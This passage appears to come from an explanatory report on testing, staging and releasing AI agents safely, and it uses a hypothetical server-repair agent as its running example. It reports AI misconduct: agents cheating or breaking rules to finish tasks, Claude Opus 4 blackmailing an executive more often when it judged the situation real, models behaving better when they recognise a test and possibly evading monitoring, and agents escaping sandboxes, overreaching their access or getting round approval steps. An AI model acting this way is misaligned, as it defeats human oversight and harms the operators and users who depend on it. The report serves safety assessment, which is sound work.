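METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs with cheating left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

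The server company will face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose that in 100 test repairs, the agent completes 60 properly, fails 25 without breaking a rule, and fixes the server by breaking a rule in the remaining 15. Its success rate is 60% if the company counts rule-breaking as failure, 71% if it discards those runs, and 75% if it counts every working server as a success. The 15 violations matter more to the decision than any of these percentages, so the company should report all three counts. It should also decide what counts as a violation before it sees the results, because people are tempted to excuse unclear cases when a release date is near.

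METR thinks the wording of a task and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A violation rate therefore describes a whole design, so the company can't reuse one from a benchmark that gave the same model different instructions.

### Agents that recognise a test

These calculations assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does on real jobs, but there is some evidence against this. In the blackmail experiments by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This comparison groups the runs by the model's own remarks, so the difference doesn't prove that its belief caused the behaviour. Still, we would expect such a difference if models behave better when they suspect a test.

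In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models could distinguish evaluations from real use in records of conversations and agent runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, and this ability may have too. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no rate. Recognition can also be mere suspicion, as with the agent that was convinced throughout a simulated year that its vending business was a test.

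Test results can be badly distorted even if the agent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of the jobs it thinks are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will break the rule in only 0.5% of test runs, and it will have a 22% chance of getting through 300 runs without a violation. More runs would give the company a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate, but wouldn't correct the underestimate of how often the agent breaks the rule in real jobs.

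The company can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real faults from its logs on a copy of its servers. It can also run the same fault twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as invented customer names, and once without them. If the agent breaks more rules in the second version, its good behaviour in the first is weak evidence that it will follow the rules in real use.

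The model's written reasoning may also reveal when it recognises a test. Guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would have developers track how often this happens and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But a low rate of remarks about being tested is reassuring only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. For that reason, the guidelines also say the automated graders used in training should not see the model's reasoning.

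### Releasing the agent in stages

Staged release gives the agent real jobs before it has the power to do much harm. The server company could start by letting the agent read live data and propose repairs for an engineer to carry out. The agent could then repair one unimportant server with approval for each change, then handle routine faults on a few servers alone, and only later manage the rest. The company should decide in advance what would move the agent back a stage, and it should practise moving it back.

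Observation can help catch problems like the forgotten cost-saving program. In the second stage, the program would switch off an unimportant server, and an engineer would find out with almost no harm done.

OpenAI's experience with its model for very long tasks supports this approach. The company's existing tests had missed the failures that appeared in limited internal use, including the unauthorised post to GitHub. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. It reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the first several weeks after restoring access.

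Some of the actions that OpenAI's new safeguards missed are less reassuring, although OpenAI judged them all to be low severity. The agent once tried, without good reason, to connect to other employees' machines. Another time, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented this. That mistake might be a nuisance on a researcher's machine, but it would cause an outage on the company's web servers. The company therefore has to judge severity by what its own agent can reach.

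OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models: research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move between stages. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains more access, its alignment and the controls around it become more important.

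A month of real work also lets the company estimate the agent's failure rate. If the agent does 3,000 jobs without a failure, its true failure rate on similar jobs is probably below 0.1%. This assumes that the company notices every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the limit rises to 0.2%. And a quiet month doesn't show how the agent would cope with the busiest week of the year.

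Staging works only for failures that the company can survive. It doesn't help if the agent's first failure is to delete every customer record, so the limits on its permissions must be in place from the first stage.

### What incident counts include and miss

Other organisations' agents will produce far more kinds of failure than one company sees. The AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory collects such cases. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 cases for July, nearly double the number for June.

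According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory counts cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals and sets out a method for finding cases using publicly available information (open-source intelligence). The Observatory's count includes relatively minor rule-breaking as well as agents that lied to users or got round a requirement for human approval.

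A method based on public information can't find incidents that nobody noticed or that a company kept private. OpenAI, for instance, shared some internal incidents with METR as part of the June evaluation. The definition also leaves out a lot of what can go wrong with a planning agent, such as the server agent's endless restarts and its collision with the cost-saving program, neither of which involves anything covert.

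Use of agents probably didn't double in a month, so growth in use alone is unlikely to explain the rise in July. Agents may have become worse, but the attack on Hugging Face also became public that month, and people may have been quicker to notice and report strange behaviour. The Observatory's total, like METR's 44 clear cases, can't be turned into a failure rate because it comes without the number of jobs that agents did.

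These collections are most useful as a source of tests. An engineer can read how an agent got around an approval step and test whether her own design allows it. To measure how often violations happen, the company needs its own log that counts both jobs and violations. If it recorded three violations in 2,000 jobs one month and five in 5,000 the next, the number of violations would have risen, but the rate would have fallen from 0.15% to 0.10%.

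The log should include attempts that a safeguard blocked. Mowshowitz similarly criticises OpenAI's proposal, arguing that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if something prevents it. A blocked attempt does no harm, but the company can learn from it what the agent would do if the block failed.

### The release review

The company can then review the design one choice at a time. For each, it needs evidence that the safeguard is in place and a sign that would show it had failed:

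| Design choice | Evidence that it is in place | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The code refuses a restart while customers are on the server. | The log contains steps in an order that the design forbids. |
| Objective | The outside test orders agree with what real customers experience. | Uptime improves while complaints or missing updates increase. |
| Permissions | An engineer using the agent's account can't do what the agent may not do. | The agent gets a forbidden result through another program. |
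| Approvals | Engineers reject the bad requests that the company plants. | They approve nearly everything within seconds. |
| Planning horizon | In simulation, the agent ignores access that only later jobs need. | It asks for rights that its current job doesn't require. |
| Stopping | With a broken health check, the run ends at its limit and leaves the server safe. | New runs keep starting on the same fault. |
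| Delegation | The turns used by all the helpers add up to no more than the job's budget. | An agent that nobody authorised works on the job. |
| Surroundings | The company has run the agent alongside every program that reacts to it. | A server changes and no engineer or agent changed it. |
| Monitoring | Planted violations raise an alarm within a set time. | Someone outside the company notices a problem first. |
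| Withdrawal | Engineers have practised stopping the agent and taking over its work. | A scheduled task or helper is still running afterwards. |

A gap in the evidence column is a reason to delay the release or remove the ability that lacks evidence. The signs in the last column belong in the monitoring system, because people are unlikely to reread the table during an outage.

### Whether assurance before release can be enough

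Industries such as aviation and nuclear power bring this kind of evidence together in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The server company might claim that its agent will not delete customer records, arguing that the agent has no access to the database and that no program with access will delete records for it. The permission tests support the first part of this argument. A reviewer might then point out that the database team has its own agent that accepts requests, and the company would have to restrict that agent or withdraw the claim.

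On the engineering view, an argument like this can justify a release without establishing the agent's objectives, because the limits work whatever the model does. AISI takes this position on test environments, saying that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. The argument covers only the use it describes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A safety case for an agent that clears disks therefore doesn't cover the same agent with access to the database.

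Many alignment researchers doubt that such limits will last, because a more capable agent can find more ways round them. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, got past a sandbox that had stopped its earlier models. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, they may be safer, or they may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR argues that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule out evasion, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

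OpenAI's own proposal accepts part of each view. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the process would work:

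- Someone other than the authors of the safety case writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company puts into effect a plan to pause every affected run.

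Most of this would suit the server company too, and the dissent report would take perhaps a day of an engineer's time. The vetoes are harder to judge, since everyone who holds one works for the company that wants to finish the run. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is also uneasy about its enumeration of risks, which has the same weakness as a list of prohibitions.

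As The Indian Express points out, the proposal also applies only to training, not to a model's use inside or outside the company. OpenAI described its reviews for those stages in November and said that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

Outside assessors could make such cases more credible if they had enough access. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those of METR's June evaluation, when OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on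 private information. Mowshowitz still considers them well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

How much this dispute matters to a designer depends on what her agent can do. If the server agent can only read logs and clear temporary files, a few permission limits rule out most serious harm, and she can test them without knowing anything about the model's motives. If it has administrator rights and an internet connection, her safety case depends on the model not finding a way around the remaining limits, and tests of an earlier model are poor evidence that it won't. The safety case should therefore name the model version it covers and expire when the company replaces that model.
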